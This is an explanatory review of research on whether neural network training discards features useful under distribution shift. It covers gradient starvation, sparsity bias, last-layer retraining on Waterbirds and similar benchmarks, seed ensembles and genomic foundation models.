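# Does training discard useful features, and do ensembles of similar networks help under distribution shift?

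## Features, distribution shift and ensembles

A neural network that classifies images passes a picture's pixels through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before, and the last one gives a label. What each layer computes is fixed by the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the network labels a large set of examples well. A trained network can be very accurate on pictures that resemble its training examples and much less accurate on others. Researchers disagree about why. Some think training discards, or never produces, the measurements needed to classify the other pictures, while others think the network computes these measurements but uses them poorly. One practical proposal is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and combine the results.

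### Features, representations and probes

A common test case is Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which birds from one photo collection stand in front of landscapes from another. The classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that 4,555 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images.

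A feature is a number that a network computes from its input and that later layers can use. In a bird classifier, one feature might be large when the picture contains a long bill and another when much of the picture is blue, though real features are rarely this clear-cut. A representation is the set of features at a given layer, usually the one just before the output layer. For each class, the output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A core feature, such as the bird's shape, predicts the label wherever people use the classifier. A spurious feature, such as the background, predicts it only in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified 98.1% of Waterbirds test images correctly on average, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its frequency in the training data, but only 74.9% for its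 worst combination.

To find out what a representation offers, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier, called a probe, on its features. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared a probe to a thermometer because it measures one layer without changing the network. A layer can also contain information that a linear classifier can't use. Raw pixels, for example, contain all the information in a picture, but a linear classifier does badly on them. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits, which hold the same information in a form that a person facing the lion couldn't use.

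Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, turn the probe into a definition. Let $\Phi$ be a representation, $P$ a distribution of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, and $\ell$ a loss, meaning a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The best that a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ can do with $\Phi$ is

$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\mathbf{w}^\top\Phi(x),\,y)\big].$$

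A representation $\Phi_1$ then contains something that $\Phi_2$ lacks if adding $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$ helps, that is, if $C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)<C_P^*(\Phi_2)$. Whether it helps depends on the distribution $P$. Suppose that under $P$ every bird stands in front of its usual background. A representation with a perfect background feature then gains nothing from adding the bird's shape. But under another distribution $Q$, where backgrounds vary at random, only the shape is useful. So two representations can perform equally well on the training data and very differently on other data, and measurements on the training distribution alone would not reveal this.

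### Training, pretraining and fine-tuning

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training examples. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The average loss does not measure how useful a feature would be on other data.

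Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which the algorithm makes its usual update and then subtracts $\gamma\lambda\theta$ from each weight $\theta$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate (the step size) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. For language models, $\lambda=0.1$ is more or less the default. With a learning rate of 0.001, each weight then loses one ten-thousandth of its value at every step. A weight will shrink toward zero unless the gradient of the loss keeps counteracting the decay, so weight decay is an obvious possible cause when redundant features disappear.

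Large models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and differs from ordinary training mainly in that it starts from the pretrained weights. Han and colleagues define plasticity as how well a pretrained model learns something new during fine-tuning, and measure it by fine-tuning the model and testing it on the new task.

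Fine-tuning and probing can lead to different conclusions about the same network. A probe can only use existing features, whereas fine-tuning can change them, so a good score after fine-tuning does not prove that the pretrained network already had the feature. Pretraining also complicates the bird example, because Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and may well have had some of their bird features before training on Waterbirds.

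### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. In label shift, the classes change in frequency, but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Waterbirds is close to covariate shift, since the bird always determines the label and only the mixture of birds and backgrounds varies.

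For the dispute over features a cruder division matters more, namely whether the old output layer is still in use.

In a same-task shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) test ImageNet classifiers on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected and labelled by the original procedure. They also test classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, on pictures of the same classes from another source. The trained network can classify the new data without retraining. If it fails, the cause may be its features or the weights that its output layer gives them.

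In a new-task shift, the classes themselves are new. Zhang and Bottou train networks on ImageNet and then have them classify the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection. The old output layer is useless for these classes, so a new one has to be trained on labelled examples. Bad weights in the old layer therefore do no harm, and performance depends on which features the representation offers. The representation also has to supply more, since the new classes can differ in features that didn't matter for the old ones. Training on landbirds and waterbirds may reward a network for detecting webbed feet, but not for detecting the small differences in plumage that separate two species of gull.

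Some experiments fall between the two. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the same task but train a new output layer on a small sample in which each combination of bird and background is equally common. Their method needs labelled data for this retraining, which an ordinary same-task test does not, so their results provide little evidence about how a network would perform on the new data without it.

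### Four ways a useful feature can be missing

A network can "lack" a feature in several senses, which call for different remedies. Researchers can use probes to distinguish these senses if they have snapshots of the network from during training.

| What happened to the feature | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Training never produced it | At no layer and in no snapshot does a probe read the feature better than it does in the untrained network |
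| Training produced it and later dropped it | A probe reads it well in an earlier snapshot and worse in the final network |
| It is present, but the output layer gives it too little weight | The network errs, yet a new output layer on the same frozen features gets the answer right, after training on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label |
| It is present only in earlier layers | A probe reads it at a middle layer and does worse just before the output layer |

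Comparing a trained network with guessing, rather than with the same network before training, would credit training with features that the architecture already provides. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image classifiers before and after training on synthetic pictures whose shape, texture and colour they could control. Before training, when the weights were still random, a probe could identify colour perfectly from one network's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the picture piece by piece). On pictures of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, probes of untrained networks also identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

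One result from the same experiments doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly, but training had made the shape information already present in the untrained network less readable at some layers.

The rows can also overlap, because a feature may disappear from the last layer during training but remain in an earlier one. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, tested for this by attaching probes to every layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and using them to classify images from ten other classes. In most of their experiments, the most accurate probe was on a layer before the last.

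If a linear probe fails to detect a feature, the feature may be absent, or it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. A new output layer that succeeds is better evidence, but it proves only that the feature is present. Without the balanced data used to train that layer, nobody would have known which features to trust.

### Three ways to combine networks

A seed ensemble consists of several networks trained identically except for the random seed. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that random initial weights and a random order of examples were enough for good results, even though every network saw the whole training set. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for sets of five small language models that differed in their initial weights, the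 order of their data, or both. Either source of randomness alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and the order of the data helped somewhat more than the initial weights.

The usual way to combine the members is to average their predictions. With $M$ networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$, each of which gives a probability for every class, the ensemble predicts

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

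Each member keeps its own output layer, so the method needs no new data under a same-task shift. However, training its $M$ networks takes $M$ times as much compute as training one (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025), and every prediction requires a pass through each member.

Zhang and Bottou instead concatenate the representations, placing the features of all the networks side by side, and train one new classifier on them. Using the result takes about the same amount of computation, since every network still has to run. Ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 23.5 million weights, have 235 million weights in total. The new classifier also needs labelled data, though a new-task shift would require training a classifier in any case.

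Concatenation is the more flexible of these two methods. Averaging the members' raw scores (before converting them into probabilities) gives a linear classifier on the concatenated features, with each member's output weights divided by $M$. A classifier trained on the concatenated features can therefore always match that average on its training data, and can improve on it by giving more weight to the features that suit the task. With few labelled examples, this flexibility may hurt performance instead, and Zhang and Bottou report that the better method depends on the task and its data.

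In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) average the weights of $k$ fine-tuned networks, position by position, into a single network of the original size. Running the averaged network takes as much compute as running one of the originals, while running all $k$ as an ensemble takes $k$ times as much.

Weight averaging requires networks with a common origin. In two networks trained from different initial weights, the neuron at a given position may serve entirely different purposes, and the average of the two networks is then meaningless. Wortsman and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning all their networks from the same pretrained weights. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that if two networks shared a long enough early stretch of training, the loss stayed low all along the straight line between their final weights.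 When they shared no early training, the loss did not stay low along that line, even if the rest of their training was the same. Weight averaging can thus combine several fine-tuning runs, but it cannot simply replace an ensemble of networks trained from scratch.

### Two questions and four positions

Researchers dispute whether ordinary training discards, or fails to learn, features that would help on other data. They also dispute whether combining networks that differ in little but their random seed works better under distribution shift than using a single network of similar size.

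Zhang and Bottou argue that a single training run misses useful features because it tends not to accumulate those that do not further reduce the training error, a tendency known as sparsity bias. Zhang's *AI for the Open-World* (2025) compares the result to a toolbox that is too small. Kirichenko and colleagues hold that ordinary training often learns the core features well even when the network's answers depend on spurious ones, and that the problem is mostly in the output layer's weights. Zhang and Bottou also find that concatenating networks that differ only in their seed works better than using a single network of equal size, especially on new tasks, and Yunis has since observed the same effect. Abe and colleagues, who average predictions and keep the task fixed, find that one larger network does as well as an ensemble. They also find that ensembles show no effective robustness, meaning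 that their accuracy on shifted data is no higher than their accuracy on ordinary data predicts.

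## The case that training discards features

Zhang and Bottou prove that even if a network reaches the lowest possible loss on its training distribution, its representation can lack features that are useful on another distribution. They also argue that real training tends to produce such representations. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but the argument about real training is less secure because it relies on theory for much simplified networks and on experiments that mostly allow other explanations. Zhang thinks this matters because a system that has to learn new tasks from a few examples needs to have suitable features already.

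### What perfect training guarantees

Recall that $C_P^*(\Phi)$ is the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach with the representation $\Phi$ on the distribution $P$. Adding features can't raise it, because the classifier can always give the new features zero weight:

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)\le C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

If adding $\Phi_1$ to $\Phi_2$ doesn't lower the loss, then $\Phi_2$ contains all the information in $\Phi_1$, where "information" means whatever a linear classifier can use to predict the label. Two representations carry equivalent information if either one alone allows as low a loss as both together.

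This is a stronger condition than having the same loss. Two representations could have the same loss but each fail on a different tenth of the images, and a classifier that used both might fail on none.

Now suppose training chooses the features as well as the classifier's weights, with no limit on the number or kind of features, and that $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ both reach the minimum loss, $C$. Their union is also a representation, so its loss can't be below $C$. Adding features never raises the loss, so the union's loss is exactly $C$. The two representations therefore carry equivalent information.

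Averaging the predictions of two such networks doesn't help either. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the best linear classifiers on $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$. Each is also a classifier on the union, with zero weight on the other's features, and each reaches the union's minimum loss $C$. Zhang and Bottou assume a convex loss, which means that the loss of a mixture of two predictions is never more than the same mixture of their losses. The loss of $\lambda f_1+(1-\lambda)f_2$ is therefore at most $C$, and it can't be lower, because no classifier on the union does better than $C$. (Real networks fall short of this ideal, so ensembles of them do still improve somewhat on the training distribution.)

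Any of these equalities can fail on another distribution $Q$, because each is about an average over $P$. In the earlier bird example, a perfect background feature and a perfect shape feature carry equivalent information only when every bird has its usual background.

However, a representation with both features also reaches the minimum loss. The theorem therefore shows that minimising the loss on $P$ doesn't require keeping both features, but not that training discards anything. Whether a network keeps both must depend on the training algorithm.

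### How one feature could crowd out another

In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) argue that a feature lasts only if it lowers the training error given all the other features already in the network. Features emerge during training more or less at random. If a background feature emerges first, it lowers the error and the gradient strengthens it. A shape feature that emerges later would be just as useful on its own, but it adds almost nothing once the network has the background feature, so the gradient does little to maintain it, and noise or weight decay can wear it away. Zhang and Bottou call a feature "weakly relevant" if it helps when added to some subset of the other features but not when added to all of them. They want to save these features because they can be found from the training data and may be useful under another distribution.

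They illustrate this with a logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, in which each of $n$ features predicts the label perfectly. If the classifier relies on a single feature, it fails on new data where that feature is missing. But plain gradient descent wouldn't necessarily produce such a classifier. If the features are identical and all weights start at zero, every weight gets the same gradient, so they all grow together. For one feature to dominate, it has to be stronger than the others or start with a larger weight.

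This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some, so that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. The cause is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the network's score favours the correct label. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when $m=0$ and about 0.007 when $m=5$. So once the background has brought an example's margin to 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning anything else, including the shape of the bird, than at $m=0$.

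*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with points in a plane. When a straight line couldn't quite separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a narrow gap along the horizontal axis separated the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

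They also prove a theorem, for networks so wide that the output is effectively a linear function of the weights. They divide what the network can learn into independent directions, which they call features. Feature $j$ has strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to it. For two features that overlap slightly in the examples where they occur, with $s_1^2>s_2^2$,

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0.$$

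Making the dominant feature stronger thus weakens the network's response to the other. But in this idealised network, the features are fixed before training, so a new linear classifier on the same features could still use the starved one. The theorem therefore explains how a network comes to neglect a feature but doesn't show that the feature disappears.

Their experiments leave the same question open. In Colored MNIST, a network must tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so no method can be expected to score above 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large output scores, which stops the easy feature from dominating, and reached 68.4%. They chose the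 settings with access to the test environment, which inflates the result. Both networks had learned colour, since both were right just 9.4% of the time on coloured images without any digit. The penalty must therefore have worked by getting the network to use shape more. The ordinary network must also have made some use of shape, since colour alone would have given it only about 10% on the test images. Its low score could mean that it learned shape poorly, or that it learned shape well but colour outweighed it.

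Gradient starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant features also work on the test data, failing to learn the weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting.

### Sparsity bias

Zhang and Bottou also support their argument with the finding that gradient training is biased toward sparse solutions even without weight decay. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) attributes this bias to the combination of large steps and random batches. With large steps, the loss soon stops falling because the weights jump from one side of a valley of the loss surface to the other. Meanwhile, the differences between batches keep randomly perturbing the weights.

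In the simplest network that Andriushchenko and colleagues study, the weight on each input is a product $uv$ of two trained numbers. The random part of each change in $u$ is proportional to $v$, and vice versa. Such noise tends to shrink both numbers. For example, a number that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up at 99% of where it started, and after many such changes it is close to zero. The gradient keeps up the weights needed to fit the data, while the others shrink. Earlier theory shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, training these simple networks ends near the sparsest solution. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the same happens in deep networks.

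Their measurements support it. For each layer, they computed the average share of units active on a given input, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the output of a deep image classifier, the share was typically 10% to 20% after training with large steps and 50% to 60% after training with small ones. They used no weight decay in these experiments.

These numbers are weak evidence that training discards features. Even if only a tenth of the units are active on each image, different images can activate different units, so the layer as a whole may still represent many features. It also isn't clear that the small-step networks had richer features. Their early and middle layers stayed close to their random initial weights, which suggests that they had learned few features, and they did worse on ordinary test images. The measurements do establish that large steps simplify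 a network's activity. Zhang and Bottou describe their own use of this literature as oversimplified, which seems fair.

An experiment by Zhang and Bottou themselves gives a more direct sign of crowding out. They joined four ResNet-50 networks with a single output layer and trained them together on ImageNet, then fitted a separate linear classifier to each network's features. One network's features gave 74.3% accuracy on the training images, and the other three gave 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. All four had the same architecture and saw the same data, so the weak ones could presumably have learned useful features if trained alone. Most of the features seem never to have developed, which fits starvation better than the idea that training builds features and later removes them.

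### Snapshots from a single run

To test whether features disappear during training, Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a single run. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and two image datasets: CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes from ImageNet. Each network trained on some of the classes and was tested on others. In each test, it was given one or five labelled images from each of five new classes and then classified other images from those classes.

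They concatenated the features of the five snapshots and trained a new classifier on them. They did the same with five networks from separate runs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a classifier that compares the directions of feature vectors.

| Representation | CUB, 1 image per class | CUB, 5 images | MiniImageNet, 1 image | MiniImageNet, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single snapshot | 65.6 | 81.8 | 55.7 | 75.5 |
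| One ordinary run | 69.2 | 84.4 | 57.5 | 76.5 |
| Five snapshots of one run | 73.7 | 87.3 | 62.9 | 81.1 |
| Five separate runs | 76.2 | 88.9 | 63.6 | 81.2 |

The five snapshots did nearly as well as the five separate runs. With a linear classifier and one image per class, the snapshots did better, at 72.6% on CUB against 67.0% for the separate runs. Zhang and Bottou infer that training produces diverse features and then discards them, when it could have accumulated them.

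Zhang and Bottou also trained a single ResNet-18 to reproduce the outputs of all five snapshots. It scored 75.2% on CUB with one image per class and 62.0% on MiniImageNet, about the same as the concatenated snapshots, which provide five times as many features. The larger number of features alone therefore doesn't explain the snapshots' advantage. A network of the original size has room for whatever they contribute, so lack of capacity can't be why the original run ended without it.

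Noise is harder to rule out. The run used an unusually high learning rate of 0.8, and even its best snapshot did worse than an ordinary run. If the snapshots contained much the same features with different errors, combining them or training one network to imitate all five would cancel some of the errors and raise the score. The evidence that training discards features would be much stronger if a probe could read a particular feature, such as the colour of a bird's wing, well in an early snapshot and poorly in the last one. The experiment shows that the final network is missing something its earlier versions could help supply, but not what that is.

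### A mixture that contains the target task

In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that even pretraining on everything wouldn't ensure that a network learns the features it needs. They construct an example in which pretraining includes the target task and the network still misses a feature that the task needs.

Their network can compute only two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and there are four tasks. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the values of $(\varphi_1,\varphi_2)$, and each fraction is the share of the task's examples with those values.

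| Task | Positive examples | Negative examples | Sufficient feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,0)$: ½ | $(0,1)$: ¼, $(0,-1)$: ¼ | $\varphi_1$ |
| 2 | $(-1,0)$: ½ | $(0,1)$: ¼, $(0,-1)$: ¼ | $\varphi_1$ |
| 3 | $(1,0)$: ¼, $(-1,0)$: ¼ | $(0,1)$: ½ | $\varphi_2$ |
| 4 | $(1,0)$: ¼, $(-1,0)$: ¼ | $(0,-1)$: ½ | $\varphi_2$ |

A linear classifier can solve each task on its own. For task 1, it can do so by predicting "positive" whenever $\varphi_1>\tfrac12$. But a mixture of all four tasks contains all four points, with the positive points opposite each other and the negative points opposite each other, so no straight line separates positive from negative. The best linear classifier gets only the rarest point wrong.

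Suppose the mixture contains tasks 1 to 4 in the proportions 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%. The points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ make up 32.5%, 17.5%, 27.5% and 22.5% of the data. The rule $\varphi_1>\tfrac12$ misclassifies only $(-1,0)$, so its accuracy is 82.5%, the maximum possible. Adding $\varphi_2$ can't improve on this, so a network with a sparsity bias drops it. A new linear classifier on $\varphi_1$ can still solve tasks 1 and 2. On tasks 3 and 4 its accuracy is at most 75%, compared with 100% from training directly on either task, because a single threshold can't separate $0$ from both $1$ and $-1$.

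The result depends on the classifier being linear. The absolute value $|\varphi_1|$ is 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one, so an output layer that could compute it would solve all four tasks, and the mixture too, using only the feature that the network kept. Two ordinary hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The feature $\varphi_1$ therefore already determines the label, though not in a form that a linear classifier can use. This is consistent with Zhang and Bottou's definition of information, but it is a weaker conclusion than "the network has lost what it needs".

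Yang and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that fine-tuning on a small dataset moves the weights only a little, and that for small changes the output is roughly linear in the weights. Fine-tuning is then like training a linear classifier whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and the four-point pattern could occur among those features too. But there is one such feature for every weight in the network, so they may well include a feature that is missing from the last layer.

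The example also needs a fairly strong sparsity bias. Although $\varphi_2$ corrects no more mistakes in the mixture above, it would still lower the cross-entropy loss a little, because more of the negative examples have $\varphi_2=1$ than $\varphi_2=-1$. The same is true of nearly every such mixture, so the perfect training assumed in Zhang and Bottou's theorem would keep $\varphi_2$. Yang and colleagues also assume that pretraining leaves some errors uncorrected, and accept that a network with no training error on the whole mixture would have learned every feature. Their example is best read as showing a possible failure of networks that can't fit all their data, and how often this failure happens is an empirical question.

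For real networks, Yang and colleagues cite results that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained by retraining the output layer on images that combine a spurious picture with a core one. When the two pictures agreed in 99% of the original training images, a new output layer trained on balanced data reached 94% accuracy on one dataset and 81% on another. Networks trained on balanced data from the start reached 97% and 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to core features that the first network never learned. But the gaps are much smaller than they would be if it had learned no core features, since guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%.

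### Small supervised models against pretrained ones in genomics

Yang and colleagues' most ambitious example comes from models of DNA. Several groups have pretrained "foundation models", meant to serve many purposes, on billions of DNA letters. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared such models with convolutional networks trained only on each task's data. The 18 tasks included finding where a cell splices RNA and predicting chemical changes to histones, the proteins around which DNA winds.

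| Model | Weights | Pretrained? | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, tuned for each task | up to 10.5 million | No | 0.761 | 3.69 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | Yes | 0.725 | 4.69 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | Yes | 0.700 | 3.81 |
| NT-Multispecies | 2.5 billion | Yes | 0.697 | 4.08 |
| Wide ResNet, not tuned in this way | 2.0 million | No | 0.694 | 6.83 |

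Yang and colleagues conclude that the foundation models have learned some of the important features but not all, and that larger scale doesn't fix this. The results show that pretraining on a vast amount of DNA doesn't guarantee good performance, but they are poor evidence about the reason.

The winning method searched for a suitable architecture for each task, and without that search the Wide ResNet fell behind several of the pretrained models. Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' scores from an earlier paper, so those models didn't get the same treatment. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark that tests 40 genomic models on 100 tasks under one protocol, cites differences in evaluation as a reason it is hard to compare results between papers. The winning method's lead also comes largely from the histone tasks. When Xu and colleagues cut the training data for each task to a fifth, two foundation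 models came out ahead. In their satellite imaging tests, larger foundation models did consistently better than smaller ones, contrary to the idea that scale brings no benefit.

Other comparisons are mixed. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two established supervised models did well on particular tasks but were less consistent across tasks than pretrained ones. In *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025), pretraining on a task's own DNA sequences, without the labels, helped with finding genes but made little difference to histone tasks. Labelled data alone may be enough for histone tasks.

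A more basic problem is that most of these models were pretrained to predict hidden or upcoming pieces of DNA, which is nothing like the target tasks. Yang and colleagues' argument is about a training mixture that includes the target task and its labels, so these models' failures don't test it. The features may be missing because predicting DNA never required them. Some researchers have tried to focus pretraining on the parts of the genome that regulate genes, but according to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), nobody has rigorously established whether this teaches models the logic of regulation.

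Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, suggest that DNA itself is the obstacle because its sequence is so hard to predict. They trained sets of five language models with 90 million weights each, one set on English text and two on plant DNA. The text models made confident predictions, which differed from a uniform guess by more than 10 bits on average. For the DNA models, the difference was about 3 bits or less than 1, depending on how the DNA was cut into pieces. The data mainly constrained the layers that relate pieces of the sequence to each other in the text models, whereas in the DNA models it mainly constrained the layer that looks up each piece separately. This evidence is indirect because it comes from models built for the study and is not based on their scores on biological tasks. But if it also holds for the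 large genomic models, they had few useful features to discard.

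## The case that features survive and the final layer misuses them

Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits left open whether the ordinary network had learned shape poorly or had only given colour more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the second explanation is often right. They trained a small network on a similar dataset with five classes of digits and five colours, where the colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images. On the worst combination of class and colour, its accuracy was 0%. When they kept the network's features and trained a new output layer on images with random colours, accuracy rose to 80.4%. A network trained on images with no link between colour and class reached 94.5%.

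The first network had seemed not to use shape, yet its features were enough to identify most of the digits. If this is typical, training a new output layer, which takes minutes, can fix much of the failure under distribution shift.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues divide the data into groups. Each group is one combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

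1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data and make the groups equal in size, by keeping every example of the rarest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these examples and fit a new linear classifier to them, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
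5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws, and average the weights of the ten classifiers.

In the original training data, the background helps to predict the label, so the output layer gives it a large weight. In the balanced sample it doesn't help, so the new classifier has to rely on the bird.

The two rare groups in Waterbirds have only 184 and 56 training images. The table gives percent accuracy on each dataset's worst group. It includes group DRO for comparison, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

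| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | New output layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

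Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO, which requires a group label for every training example. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify birds when most appear against their usual one.

The network could hardly have learned to recognise birds from the balanced sample, so the features must have come from earlier training. The sample contained about 500 images, and when Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on such a sample, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

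In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Without any retraining, the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The output score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to process the bird and the background almost independently and combine them only at the end, where a new set of weights can easily separate them.

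Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, observed this separation in individual neurons. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature was the product of four others. Some neurons in a small network came to respond mainly to the core feature's numbers, and others to the spurious feature's. Retraining the last layer worked mostly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons. The spurious feature did slow down learning of the core feature, especially when it was simple or strongly correlated with the label. With unlimited data the network eventually learned the core feature, but with limited data the delay led to worse results.

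### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet models

Waterbirds is artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They gave it a new output layer for nine broad classes. When they trained this layer on ordinary photographs, accuracy was 92% on objects on a black background but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Training the layer on pictures with random backgrounds improved both figures. When they added ordinary photographs to the training pictures, the network also kept most of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

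The results for texture were more mixed. ImageNet networks tend to classify a picture by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Shape bias is the percentage of such pictures that a network classifies by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to raise it by training new output layers on stylised images, which keep an object's shape but not its original texture. The table compares the resulting networks with networks in which every layer was trained on the same images. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

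| What was trained on which images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| New output layer, ordinary and stylised | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| Whole network, ordinary and stylised | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| New output layer, stylised only | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Whole network, stylised only | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

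When trained on both kinds of image, the new output layer gained 3.4 points on ImageNet-R, where full training gained 3.8, but only 0.9 points on ImageNet-C, where full training gained 5.9. The old features were apparently good enough for artistic renditions, but robustness to corruption mostly required different ones. The ordinary network's shape features were probably also weaker than they could have been. Even an output layer trained only on stylised images, where the usual textures don't help, reached a shape bias of only 34.0%.

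### What robust training changes

Group DRO might owe its success to better features or to a better output layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by retraining the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across all six datasets, which included satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points over ordinary training after retraining. On most datasets, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their output layers must already have been close to optimal.

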